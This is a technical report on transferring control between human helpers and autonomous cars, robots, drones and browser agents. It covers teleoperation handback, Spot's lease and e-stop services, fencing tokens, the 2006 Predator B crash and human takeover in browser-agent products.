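Tesla checks the connection before the helper starts, but the connection can get worse halfway through a turn. The car should therefore stop if new commands stop arriving. If it waits half a second at 10 mph before braking, it will travel 2.2 metres under an old command. It should also discard commands that arrive late in a burst, because they were meant for a position the car has already left.

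### Waymo's slower alternative

Waymo's 2 mph tool for clearing a fast lane avoids most of the steering problem. The steering angle is fixed, so the helper only decides when to start and stop the car and cannot keep turning the wheel in response to delayed video. Moving ten metres takes 11 seconds at that speed, compared with just over two at 10 mph. That is a long time with lorries approaching from behind, but still better than staying in the lane.

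The situation Waymo's tool handles has little in common with the Houston one beyond a stuck car, though Electrek calls it "almost exactly the Houston scenario". The tool moves a car onto a shoulder right next to it. The Houston car had to get out of a dead end, which probably meant reversing or turning round, and a short forward movement at a fixed angle would not have been enough.

### Choosing a path instead of steering

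Remote assistance leaves the steering to the car. Colley and colleagues tested three forms of it in ROADS, a simulator in which cars approach roadworks that they cannot or may not handle alone. The helper could choose one of the car's suggested paths, click waypoints for it to follow, or draw a path with the mouse. In all three, the car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions.

The 23 participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote control. Each tried every method with one, two, three and four cars asking for help at once, and had two minutes to get all of them through. The table gives averages across these trials. Higher scores mean better usability but a heavier workload.

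| Method | Usability (0–100) | Workload (up to 20) | Minimum inputs per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a suggested path | 82 | 6.1 | 3 |
| Click waypoints | 65 | 8.0 | 7 |
| Draw a path | 58 | 9.7 | 10 |

Participants preferred choosing a path to drawing one, and the cars stayed closer to the middle of the lane when participants chose. More cars didn't get help in time when participants drew the paths, especially if four cars were waiting.

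The last column, which assumes the helper does not zoom out, explains much of this. With four cars, choosing paths requires at least 12 inputs in two minutes, or one every ten seconds. Drawing them requires 40, or one every three seconds, which leaves the helper hardly any time to look at the road.

Colley and colleagues' figures show that people were more satisfied handling one car than two, although the paper concludes that satisfaction was highest with two cars at once. Lower scores on their scale mean more satisfaction, and the score was lower with one car. The experiment shows that people can handle several requests, but it gives no reason to think they enjoy it.

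The study also left out delay and direct driving, both of which matter for Tesla. Its simulated cars could always suggest a path that worked, whereas a real car may ask for help because it has found none. Colley and colleagues therefore recommend suggested paths as the default, with waypoints as the alternative.

Their closest evidence on direct driving comes from an earlier study by Brecht and colleagues (2024), in which eight experts from the car and teleoperation industries assessed six methods, including direct control. The experts favoured a combination of three:

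- shared control, in which the helper steers but the car can correct unsafe commands
- collaborative planning, in which the helper chooses among paths the car suggests
- perception modification, in which the helper corrects the car's interpretation of what its sensors detect.

Their choices did not include direct control. Eight opinions are not enough to establish how often each method leads to a crash, but shared control in particular would address a weakness in the Austin cases, because the car would still brake if a helper steered towards the fence by mistake.

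Direct control is still useful when a fault stops the car from planning any path, because the car then cannot suggest a path or follow waypoints. It is therefore sensible for Tesla to make direct control the last option. Given the crashes, though, it is unclear how thoroughly its helpers try the other options first. In Houston, for instance, a helper could perhaps have clicked waypoints back along the road and left the car to keep off the grass.

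One participant in the ROADS experiment asked for a way to reverse the cars, although the system already had one. A helper under pressure may likewise resort to driving the car because a safer option is hard to find on the screen.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

Remote driving is less dangerous with delivery robots than with cars. A 50 kg robot at walking pace has about 1/400 the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 10 mph, and on a wide pavement it can usually stop without blocking anyone.

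Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery service Baemin, has operated robots in the Gangnam district of Seoul since February 2025. It now has more than 20, which together travel over 7,000 km a month. They cover 99.2% of that distance without human intervention, according to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. The figure comes from the company and measures distance, although the headline refers to journeys.

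Robots could cover 99.2% of their distance alone and still need help on every trip. On a 2 km trip, the remaining 0.8% is 16 metres, roughly the width of a four-lane road, so this would happen if a helper steered every robot across one such road per trip.

Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, claims that this is roughly what happens, with staff steering the robots through "every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel". The figures are consistent with that claim, but Rojas gives no evidence for it. Lee, his source for the Seoul robots, does not report what the interventions were for.

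The distance covered with help also leaves out waiting, such as when a robot stands at a kerb for three minutes until a helper is free. If the 99.2% figure applies to a typical month, helpers steer the robots for about 56 km, which takes 11 hours at 5 km/h, out of some 420 hours of service. The robots could be stuck for much longer, and this delay matters more to a customer waiting for dinner.

One helper can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. Woowa Brothers attributes the improvement to giving helpers a task only when a robot needs them, instead of having them watch every robot continuously. But interventions per delivery have also fallen to about an eighth of their original level. That alone would let a helper who could manage two or three robots manage about 20, so it may account for most of the change.

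Serve Robotics, an American company with more than 2,000 delivery robots, announced in December 2026 that new navigation software had cut interventions by a third, according to Rojas. By the same reasoning, each helper could look after 50% more robots, provided the remaining interventions take no longer on average than before. They may take longer if the software has mainly removed the easy ones.

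People on the street sometimes help too. Rojas describes research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot. A pedestrian may push the robot one way while the remote helper drives it another, so the robot should stop its wheels when it detects a push. The helper also needs to see anyone standing next to the robot.

### Handing control back

Steakley describes how a Tesla helper takes control but not how the car gets it back. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) propose a sequence for both in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*. The car first stops in a minimal risk condition. Its software keeps calculating a path, but the car isn't allowed to set off. The helper can approve that path, switch the automation off, or specify another manoeuvre, which may include driving the car remotely. If the manoeuvre fails, the car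 remains stopped. If it succeeds, the car drives itself while the helper watches, then continues unwatched once the helper ends the session.

German law prohibited remote driving at the time, so Wolf and colleagues also drew a version without it. The rest of that part of the sequence could stay the same, because advice and remote driving start from the same stopped state and lead to the same period of watching.

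The car should also be stationary when the helper hands back control after remote driving. Otherwise the helper may let go of the steering wheel in a bend before the software starts to steer. Of the five experts Wolf and Diermeyer asked about remote driving, three described the helper returning the car to a safe state and requesting self-driving. Only two described the car checking its confidence before accepting, and one described the helper watching the car afterwards. Skipping these last two steps would save a few seconds, but they are the most likely to reveal that the car is still stuck.

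The car's check has to cover its position and path as well as its sensors and brakes, which were probably working when it asked for help. The car may now be on the wrong side of a solid line or facing the other way, so it needs to establish where it is and calculate a new path from there. It should show that path to the helper before setting off. If it cannot find a path, it should refuse to take control and stay where it is.

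The helper also has to know when the car has accepted control. The HAVOC participants were unsure when their trucks could take over again, and someone who is unsure may keep steering too long or let go too early. A clear message helps, but it can get lost. If the connection fails after the helper offers control and before the car confirms, the helper may think the car is driving itself while it is still waiting for commands. The car should stay stopped until the transfer is complete, and the software has to prevent the helper and the car's driving system from both having control at the same time.

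To hand back control successfully in Houston, the helper would also have needed to change the car's route. If the helper had avoided the stump and brought the car back to the junction, but the route still led through the dead end, the car might have turned round and driven back in. The helper would have had to change the route while the car was stopped, check the new path, hand over control and keep watching until the car had passed the turning.

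## Drones and robots: making sure only one party is in command

On 25 April 2006 an unmanned Predator B aircraft on border patrol crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, but nobody was hurt. Its pilot had moved control from one desk to another, and a lever on the second desk was in the wrong position. People operated both desks, but the same mistake is possible whenever control of a moving machine is transferred, including between a person and an agent.

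### The crash near Nogales

US Customs and Border Protection flew the aircraft from a ground station at an army airfield. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes two nearly identical consoles. The pilot, an employee of the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the other. Either console could fly the aircraft, so both had the same levers, but one lever's function depended on which console was in control.

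| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel on | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel off | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The camera operator normally left the lever in the middle.

The consoles had frozen 16 times in four and a half months. Before this flight, a technician had to swap circuit cards between the two consoles to connect the pilot's to the aircraft. The pilots took turns flying. Shortly after this pilot resumed control at 3 a.m., his console froze, and he decided to fly from the camera operator's. The checklist called for a pilot in each seat and for the levers on the two consoles to match before the switch. He was in a hurry, didn't use the checklist and left the lever in the middle.

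The recordings give the sequence to the second:

- 03:32:57: control moves to the second console
- 03:32:58: the lever is in the "stop" position
- 03:33:01: a warning of engine failure appears on a lower screen
- 03:33:15: the camera picture disappears
- 03:34:11: the aircraft turns left
- 03:35:03: the station loses all data from the aircraft.

The pilot therefore had about two minutes to push the lever forward. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concludes that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly identified the problem. But the station used the same warning tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant a lost satellite link. The written warning was on a crowded screen that did not list the most urgent items first. The pilot could tell the aircraft was losing height but not why, and he told the technician that the second console had frozen too.

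They then switched off the ground transmitter on purpose. An aircraft that loses its link is programmed to climb and fly a set route until someone restores contact, so this would have been a reasonable way to gain time if the engine had been running. Without the engine, the aircraft could not climb. It had also switched off its satellite system to save battery power, which disabled its automatic ignition. The aircraft sank below the transmitter's line of sight and hit a hillside at about 3:50. An instructor who came in just after the transmitter went off saw on the console that the levers were wrong.

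The emergency route also contained a mistake. The pilot who set up the mission had entered an altitude of 9,000 feet for the start of the route, and nobody increased it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. The NTSB does not list this among the causes, but an instruction stored for an emergency can become outdated just as a helper's answer can, and nobody is likely to check it until they need it.

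### Match the machine before taking command

The NTSB blamed the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the room. Both criticisms are fair, but a checklist is a weak safeguard when a console freezes, because people hurry then. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match, and 27 on the Predator B. The Coast Guard had a similar engine shutdown earlier, in July 2004, when a crew switched positions while flying a closely related drone, but that crew restarted the engine.

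A better rule requires the receiving side to match the machine's current state before it takes command, and the equipment should enforce that match. One proposal after the crash was to block the transfer whenever the lever positions did not match. The NTSB could not evaluate the proposal because it had not received the design details.

If the system blocks the transfer and the first console is frozen, nobody can fly the aircraft until the levers on the second console match, so the second console has to show which lever is wrong. The system could instead allow the transfer but leave the fuel valve as it is until the pilot moves the lever to the matching position. That way, the pilot can steer at once and cannot stop the engine by accident.

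Robots need the same protection. Suppose a helper takes over a robot arm that is holding a glass tank, and the helper's hand control is in the open position. If the gripper immediately matches the control's position, it drops the tank. The gripper should stay closed until the helper has closed the control too.

### How Spot decides whom to obey

Matching controls does nothing to stop two parties from sending commands at once. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, prevents that with leases. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* sets out four operations:

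- *Acquire*: a program gets the lease if nobody else holds it.
- *Take*: a program gets the lease by force. Only "a human who is aware of what they're taking control from" should order this.
- *Retain*: the holder sends regular signals to keep the lease.
- *Return*: the holder gives up the lease without waiting for it to lapse.

Any program can read the robot's cameras without a lease, so a helper can look round before taking control.

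Each new lease has a higher number than the last. The holder can delegate control by adding a number to the end of its own lease number. For example, an inspection program with lease 3 might give the navigation software lease 3.1 to walk the robot to a gauge. If a helper then takes lease 4, the robot rejects further commands from both programs. The helper doesn't need to switch off the navigation software, or even know that it was involved.

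A lease can cover the whole robot or just its legs, arm or gripper. A helper could in principle control the arm while a program controls the legs, but even with valid leases for both, this may go badly if the program starts walking away while the gripper is holding a door handle. It is safer for the helper to take the lease for the whole robot.

Other companies' software may not distinguish between acquiring a lease and taking it. In a DroneDeploy control tool for Spot, the "acquire" command takes the lease by force if someone else has it. An operator who has read only Boston Dynamics' definitions might expect the command to be refused if the robot is busy, and so interrupt a colleague who is steering it down a staircase.

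### When the commander falls silent

If Spot loses contact with the holder, the lease becomes "stale" and another program may acquire it. If contact resumes before another program acquires it, the lease becomes "fresh" again and the holder can continue.

That settles who may command the robot next, but the robot also needs instructions for the time until then. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* lets a program set in advance what the robot will do if the program stops communicating. In the example given, Spot records the event after 10 seconds of silence, starts an automatic return after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. The return may bring the robot back into radio range, but it has only ten seconds before the motors shut off, enough to travel ten metres at one metre a second.

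These instructions could interrupt the work of whoever takes command next. Suppose a helper's tablet loses contact and an agent acquires the lease six seconds later. If the tablet's instructions still applied, the motors would shut off 19 seconds into the agent's work. A program can prevent this by tying its instructions to its lease. Spot then deletes them as soon as it issues a newer lease.

Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* also advises that programs send short commands and keep repeating them, so that the robot stops if the program fails. While a helper holds the stick forward, the program might send "walk forward for half a second" five times a second. If the link breaks, Spot walks for at most another half-second. A single command to walk for a minute would be easier to send but much more dangerous.

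### Letting the joystick win

Many robots use a simpler arrangement, a switch that ranks the sources of commands. The documentation of ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used set of open-source robot software, describes one called twist_mux. It receives speed and steering commands from several sources, each with a priority from 0 to 255, and passes on those from the source with the highest priority. In the example settings, a joystick and a tablet have priority 100, a keyboard 90 and the robot's own navigation 10.

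The helper can take over quickly, without negotiation. Once the helper moves the joystick, its commands override those from the robot's navigation software. STRANDS's *Scitos cmd vel mux* describes a similar setup for the Scitos robot, in which the joystick gets priority only while the helper holds down a button called a dead-man switch.

Handing control back works less well. If no joystick command arrives for half a second, twist_mux passes on the navigation software's commands instead, whether the helper has finished, is thinking or has lost the connection. If a helper stops the robot at a doorway and lets go of the joystick to think, the robot may set off again.

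The half-second is counted from when the last command arrived, not when the helper sent it, so a late burst of joystick commands still overrides navigation. A lease number might not block these commands if the helper still held the same lease, but a time limit on each command would.

Locks in ROS partly solve this problem. A helper can set a lock that blocks navigation but not the joystick, so that the robot stays put when the helper lets go. The designer can also make the lock engage if its own signal stops, so that losing that signal keeps the robot in place. Losing only the joystick signal still returns control to navigation unless the lock is set.

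The same documentation advises against giving two sources the same priority, although its example does so with the joystick and the tablet. If one helper used the joystick and another used the tablet, the robot might receive commands from both in turn. A lease would make one of them wait or openly take over from the other.

### Four kinds of race

Agent and helper can get in each other's way in four main ways.

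| What goes wrong | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Both act at once | The helper steers left round a pillar while the agent steers right | A lease |
| A command lands in a changed situation | The helper tells the robot to reverse after it has freed itself | A number that ties each answer to a situation |
| Each waits for the other | The helper has returned control, but the agent expects a further instruction | A deadline, and a rule about who acts when it passes |
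| A queued action runs after takeover | The helper reaches for a box just as the arm starts a movement the agent planned earlier | Cancelling the queue at takeover |

If the agent and the helper each wait for the other to act, the robot may be left standing in a fire exit. A deadline alone can make matters worse, because if both stop waiting after ten seconds, they will both act at once. The rule has to specify which of them acts when time runs out. For instance, the agent could repeat its question after ten seconds and alert another helper after thirty, while the robot stays where it is.

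Queued commands can stay in effect for days. Formant, which makes software for managing robot fleets, has described a queue that holds commands for a disconnected robot for up to 72 hours. A helper could send a disconnected robot to its charging station on Monday, give up when nothing happens, and have a colleague wheel it into a workshop. If someone reconnects the robot on Wednesday, it could set off for the charging station while a technician is working on it.

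Formant's robots also keep at most ten waiting commands and drop the oldest when an eleventh arrives. This is sensible if the commands are alternatives, but risky if they are steps in a sequence. If the dropped command is "lower the arm" and the next is "drive under the shelf", the robot drives under the shelf with its arm up.

The robot should therefore check the lease when an action starts, as well as when the action is queued. If an action is already under way when the helper takes over, the robot needs to stop it too, in a way that suits the action. For example, a robot with one foot in the air should put that foot down before it stops.

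A cancelled action may still have happened. A service from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, may list a command as timed out, but the device can later report that it carried the command out. A helper who sees the time-out and sends "reverse three metres" again may move the robot six metres. "Go to this point on the map" is safer because repeating it doesn't change where the robot ends up.

### An answer to a question the robot has settled

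Numbering a robot's situations can stop a late answer from causing harm. In an invented example, a warehouse robot has a wheel caught on a pallet, and the edge of a loading dock is four metres behind it.

| Time | Robot | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops, in state 7, and sends a request marked 7 | |
| 5 s | | Studies the video and decides that the robot should back away |
| 8 s | Finds its wheel free, enters state 8 and starts to reverse two metres | |
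| 8.1 s | | Still sees the robot stuck; sends "reverse three metres", marked 7 |
| 8.3 s | Compares 7 with 8, refuses the command and sends a new picture | |
| 10 s | Finishes reversing and drives round the pallet | Sees that no help is needed |

The helper's command made sense given the picture on the screen, but without the number, the robot might have reversed two metres on its own and then another three for the helper, ending up off the dock.

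The state number has to change when the robot starts to move. If it changed only after the robot finished reversing, the robot would still be in state 7 at 8.3 seconds and would accept the command.

A time limit like May Mobility's would probably have let this command through, because it was only 0.2 seconds old when it arrived. It might also reject a good answer that took the helper two minutes, even if nothing had changed.

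Deciding what counts as a new state is harder. If the state number went up with every camera frame, the robot would refuse every answer. If it went up only when the robot moved, a worker could step behind a stationary robot and the number would stay the same. So the robot still has to check for obstacles as it carries out the command.

Some products already give each question an ID. When Spot needs a decision during a mission, the control software in DroneDeploy's *Missions* publishes a question, and the helper's answer must include its ID. Wren AI's *Answer a clarification question* describes the same idea for a software agent. Wren AI rejects an answer if the question is unknown, has already been answered or belongs to another turn of the conversation.

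A question's ID does not change with the situation, though. If someone parks a forklift behind the robot while it waits for an answer, the question is still open and the answer's ID still matches. A robot that notices the forklift should withdraw the question and ask again under a new ID.

### A command from an expired lease

A state number does not determine who is in charge. In the next example, a helper is driving a robot across a yard when the connection freezes. The lease expires five seconds after its last renewal, and each driving command is valid for one second.

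| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot receives a driving command and a renewal from the helper, who holds lease 12 |
| 0.5 s | The helper sends "turn left", but the network holds it up |
| 1 s | The robot's last command runs out, and it stops |
| 5 s | Lease 12 expires |
| 6 s | The agent acquires lease 13, checks the surroundings and plans a route |
| 9 s | The connection recovers, and "turn left" arrives, marked 12; the robot refuses it |

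The helper needs to know when a command is refused, or they may keep steering and wonder why nothing happens. Spot's reply to a refused command includes the current owner of the lease, so the helper's screen can show that the agent now has control.

If the connection recovers at 5.5 seconds, before the agent has acquired a new lease, the lease number offers no protection. On Spot, lease 12 would become fresh again and a command marked 12 would be valid, so the robot would need to refuse the command for being too old. Boston Dynamics' *Source code for bosdyn.client.robot_command* has an error for a command that arrives after its time limit. This check requires the helper's computer and the robot to agree on the time, and programs have to synchronise their clocks with Spot before they can command it.

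### Where leases and fencing tokens come from

Leases come from work on shared computer files. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. A copy would be out of date if someone changed the original, so the server had to get the workstation's approval before letting anyone change the file. If the workstation crashed, anyone trying to change the file could have waited forever. Gray and Cheriton therefore put a time limit on the approval requirement.

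They found that short leases worked well. In their model, a ten-second lease on an unshared file cut the traffic for checking copies to a tenth of its level without a lease, and total server load was only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never ended. A crashed workstation could hold up the others for at most ten seconds.

The same trade-off applies to a robot, though the consequences are different. A long lease leaves the robot without a commander for longer after the helper disappears, while a very short one takes control away from a helper whose connection drops briefly.

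The holder also has less time than the server grants, because the lease takes time to arrive and the two clocks may differ. Gray and Cheriton give the usable time as

*t*<sub>c</sub> = max(0, *t*<sub>s</sub> − (*m*<sub>prop</sub> + 2*m*<sub>proc</sub>) − *ε*)

where *t*<sub>s</sub> is the term the server grants, *m*<sub>prop</sub> is the time a message spends travelling, *m*<sub>proc</sub> is the time each end takes to process it, and *ε* is an allowance for clock error. With a five-second lease, 0.25 seconds of travel, 0.02 seconds of processing at each end and an allowance of 0.1 seconds, the helper's software should stop sending commands after about 4.6 seconds.

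That works only if the helper's software keeps track of the time. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a program that gets a lease with the number 33 and then freezes, perhaps while its computer frees unused memory. The lease expires, and a second program gets number 34 and changes a file. When the first program resumes, it hasn't detected the pause, so it changes the file too. Checking the clock just before the change doesn't solve this, because the program can freeze between the two steps. The network can also delay a message after the program has sent it, as happened for about 90 seconds in one incident at the software company GitHub.

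Kleppmann proposes using the numbers as fencing tokens, with the file store rejecting any number lower than the highest it has received. Hazelcast, a maker of data-storage software, traces the idea to Kleppmann's article and a Google paper on a lock service called Chubby.

The machine that carries out the commands must check their lease numbers, and it must receive the new number before any late command arrives. Spot issues its own leases, so it has number 13 immediately. If a computer in the cloud issued them, the robot might not receive number 13 until the agent sent its first command, and until then it would accept a late command marked 12. The agent should therefore send the robot its new number before starting to plan.

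Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez, 2016), whose locking method Kleppmann was criticising, objects that people often use locks where nothing can check a number, such as when moving physical objects or calling another company's service. He also asks why anyone who can detect conflicting commands at the receiving end would need a strict lock.

The first objection is partly valid for robots. A robot's computer can check the token, but the lift it calls and the door it opens usually cannot. If an agent calls a lift and a helper then takes over, the lift still comes. A token also cannot undo a command the robot has already carried out, such as letting go of a box.

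The second objection is weaker. Refusing commands from the party that has lost control protects the robot, but without a lease, the agent and helper could keep taking control from each other every second and get nothing done. antirez's *The Redlock Algorithm* does advise fencing tokens for critical applications.

### A valid lease and a bad command

A lease controls which party may send commands, but it doesn't stop that party from sending a bad one. It would not have saved the aircraft at Nogales, because only one console was in control when the fuel valve closed, and that console's command would have carried the newest number. The aircraft needed a check on the command itself, such as a request for confirmation before shutting off a working engine in flight.

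Automatic reclaim, as in the yard example, can also be dangerous. Suppose a technician uses a tablet to stop a robot and kneels to pull a strap out of its leg. The tablet then loses its wireless connection. Five seconds later the lease expires, and the agent acquires a new one and starts walking. Spot's rule that only a human should take a lease by force does not prevent this, because any program may acquire a stale lease.

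Kleppmann calls a timeout "just a guess that something is wrong". That guess may be enough to stop a robot, but it is a poor reason to let it set off again, because the agent can't tell from a missing signal why the human had control. The agent should know whether the helper was driving the robot or holding it still. If a drive was interrupted, the agent could be allowed to take back control and move the robot out of the way. If the helper was deliberately holding the robot still, the agent should wait until a person releases it, even if this takes an hour.

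A helper can also keep the lease for hours after leaving, because the helper's computer usually renews it automatically. A dead-man switch is better evidence that someone is there, but people sometimes let go of it briefly while still at the controls. Letting go should therefore stop the robot but not end the lease.

### Stopping without a lease

Someone who sees a robot about to hit a person has no time to acquire a lease and should not need one to stop it. A late or mistaken command to move can injure somebody, while the same error with a stop command usually causes only a short delay. So it makes sense for the robot to accept a stop from people whose other commands it would reject.

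Spot handles stopping separately. Under Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the robot's owner registers one or more devices that must check in regularly. If any of them sends a stop command or goes too long without checking in, the motors lose power. At each check-in, the robot sends a number and the device must return a matching answer, so a program can't keep the connection active by repeating an old message. Since version 3.3 of its software, Spot can also run without this service. People next to the robot can press a stop button at the back of its body, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*.

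Each extra stop device makes the robot easier to stop in an emergency but also more likely to stop needlessly. If three devices each lose their connection once in 100 hours of operation, the robot stops needlessly about once every 33 hours. An operator who finds this annoying may remove devices, so a few reliable ones are better.

The robot also needs a way to stop that suits the situation. Spot can cut its motor power immediately, which makes it drop, or try to halt and sit down before cutting power. Dropping may be right if its arm is pressing on someone, but not if it is halfway up a staircase with people below.

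A stop command must also keep the robot stopped. *Basic Driver Usage*, a guide to controlling Spot through ROS, lists one command that ends whatever the robot is doing and another that also blocks further movement until someone allows it. After the first, an agent that still holds the lease could set the robot moving again with its next command, so a bystander needs the second. Anyone nearby should be able to stop the robot, but only a person who has checked the scene should be able to release it.

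An aircraft in flight can't stop by sitting down, as some robots can. Cutting the engine brought down the Predator, so "stop" for a drone has to mean something like circling at a safe height, which it can do only until its fuel runs out. The emergency route at Nogales could end only in a crash somewhere along the way. The NTSB recommended that such routes keep the danger to people on the ground low and, if nobody restores the link, take the aircraft to a safe place to come down.

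## Browser and desktop agents: a person takes over the screen

Some software agents use a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. The agent takes a screenshot, a model decides what to do, the software clicks or types, and the cycle repeats. When the agent gets stuck, usually at a login, a CAPTCHA, a payment or an unclear choice, a person can do that step on the same screen. The browser often runs on a computer in a data centre, so the person works through a live picture of the browser.

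Robots like Spot reject commands from anyone without the current lease. Browser products mostly rely on the agent to pause instead, and they differ in how the agent finds out that the person has finished.

### One login from request to handback

Suppose the insurance renewal program runs on Browser Run, a Cloudflare service that provides browsers for agents. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes a handoff that works like this:

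1. The program reaches the insurer's login page and stops.
2. It starts listening for the signal that the handoff is over.
3. It creates a link to a live view of the page and sends it to the customer.
4. It requests the handoff, with an instruction such as "Please log in", and waits.
5. The customer opens the link, logs in and selects "Done" or "Failed".
6. The signal arrives, and the program reads whether the login succeeded.

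The program has to start listening before it makes the request. Otherwise it could miss an early signal and wait for a customer who has already left.

The signal is called "handoffComplete", but Cloudflare also sends it when time runs out. The program therefore has to read the result that comes with the signal, or it may carry on without being logged in. The time limit is optional and can be up to 30 minutes. If the developer sets none, the handoff never times out.

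The link has its own time limit, five minutes by default. In Cloudflare's sample code, the link lasts five minutes but the handoff lasts ten. A customer who first opens the message after seven minutes would presumably find that the link had expired, even though the program would wait another three minutes. The link should last at least as long as the handoff.

The login code may also expire before the customer arrives if the insurer sends it when the agent reaches the page. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Atomicity for Agents* that an agent that simply retries after a code expires can get into a loop or repeatedly lock the account. It would be better to let the customer press "send code".

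Cloudflare also describes a simpler method without a "Done" button, in which the program keeps checking the page for evidence of a login. On GitHub, for example, a hidden tag contains the username once someone has signed in. The tag is better evidence of a login than the button, which a customer could press on an error page, but it doesn't show that the customer has finished. They might still be correcting their phone number when the program detects the login and starts clicking. The program should wait for the customer to press the button and then check the page.

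### How the products compare

OpenAI has changed its design several times. Operator, its browser agent of January 2025, had a takeover mode for passwords and payment details (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*). OpenAI later merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it has also withdrawn (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*). The current product, ChatGPT Work, has a remote browser (OpenAI, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*). At launch, according to OpenAI, a task stopped if a site required a login. Since 25 August 2026, the user has been able to sign in through a special form (Notebookcheck, *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*).

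When an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio requests a review, it sends a written question, and the reviewer types a reply by email or in the agent's activity panel without taking over the screen. Bytebot, an open-source desktop agent, gives the user control of the whole desktop, as Bytebot's *Takeover Mode* describes.

| Product | Who starts it | Agent's input | What the agent can see | What ends it | If nobody comes or the person leaves |
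|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Agent prompts; user takes over from a menu | Paused | No screenshots | User returns control | Not given |
| ChatGPT Work | Agent, or user by asking for a link | Paused for a login; not given for a full takeover | Not the username or password in the form; not given for a full takeover | Submitting the form; not given for a full takeover | Stays paused for a login; no deadline given |
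| Copilot Studio | Agent | Paused | The written reply | Reviewer submits the reply | Run stops at the deadline |
| Cloudflare | Developer's program; a person can also open the live view | Program waits; no lock described | Program can still read the page | "Done", "Failed" or timeout | Signal reports a timeout, if the developer set one |
| Bytebot | User at any time; automatic when the agent needs help | Interrupted | Clicks, typing and screenshots | User releases control | Task stays in takeover if the user leaves the page |

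Copilot Studio has the clearest rule for an absent helper. Requests normally go only to the person who built the tool, and if that person is on holiday, the run stops. A written reply is enough to choose between two suppliers, but not to solve a CAPTCHA. Microsoft tells reviewers not to send passwords, because their replies may end up in logs that colleagues can read. For logins, Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* describes encrypted credentials that stay hidden from the model. These could supply the insurance customer's password, but not the code on their phone.

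Cloudflare's "Failed" button is useful because the person can also give a reason. The agent should then ask a different helper if the person doesn't have the account, or try again later if the site is down. Bytebot gives the user the most freedom, including the option to demonstrate a procedure and then ask the agent to repeat it.

### When the agent doesn't ask

If the agent has to start the handoff, the handoff is only as reliable as the agent's decision about when to start it. Microsoft warns that its review requests depend on a model's behaviour, so they may fail to appear when a person would want a pause, or appear when nobody needs one. It tells customers not to rely on them as a fail-safe.

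OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, a much older model than today's, asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, across 607 test tasks. At that rate, if each task had three points that needed confirmation and the misses were independent, the agent would miss at least one in 22% of tasks.

A developer can reduce this risk with fixed rules, such as always pausing before a payment. Magentic-UI has a rule like this for uploading files. The user also needs a way to take over without being asked. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with the CowPilot browser agent. As in the earlier CowPilot test, many stepped in because the agent made mistakes or repeated itself. Others had left something out of their instructions, such as the brand of toothpaste, and only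 realised when they saw the agent choosing one. An agent has little reason to ask for help in such a case, since it doesn't know that the user has a preference. Some people stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, because it had failed at the same task earlier.

Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would step in. These were 61.4 to 63.4% more accurate than the untrained models, and users rated agents with such a model 36.8% more useful. The predictions could help an agent pause at better times, but it will still miss some moments when the user would step in, so they can't replace the takeover button.

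### Stopping the agent's clicks

After a person takes the mouse, the agent might still make a click it had already planned. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance (2025)* distinguishes interrupting an agent from taking over its task, and notes that both depend on what happens to actions already in progress. The system might abort those actions, finish them or try to undo them.

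If a person takes over when the agent is about to click "Next", the system can discard the click. If the agent has just clicked "Pay", stopping the agent doesn't stop the payment, and a person who sees a frozen page might pay again. The screen should therefore show the agent's last action when the person takes over.

It is safer to block the agent's input outside the agent's own program. AWS's *update_browser_stream* describes a browser service setting that lets a developer switch the automation connection to "disabled". LlamaIndex documents one command that pauses automation so that a person can use the live view, and another that hands control back. Cloudflare's design instead relies on the developer to write the program so that it waits. Cloudflare's instructions describe nothing that would block clicks from another part of the same program that is still running.

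The problem is harder when the agent works on the user's own computer. *OpenGCUA (2026)* notes that the user may keep working, so the agent cannot assume it alone controls the pointer, the keyboard or the active window. If the agent brings a chat window forward while the user is typing a password, the password could end up in the chat. The agent should work in the background where it can, and get the user's agreement before working in the foreground.

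Sometimes the controls don't work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf (2026)*, a study of how such interactions fail, found that users who regained control generally did so from outside the interface, such as through a second device or an administrator. There should also be a stop control outside the agent's window, because a takeover button inside it is little use if the window freezes.

### Finished, failed or gone

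When the screen stops changing, the person may have finished, given up or gone to find a bank card, and the agent may have to work out which.

Bytebot doesn't distinguish between them. It tells users to release control before they leave the task page, because otherwise the task stays in takeover. Staying in takeover prevents the agent from clicking on a half-completed form, but someone who closes the page without releasing control may find the next day that the task has made no progress.

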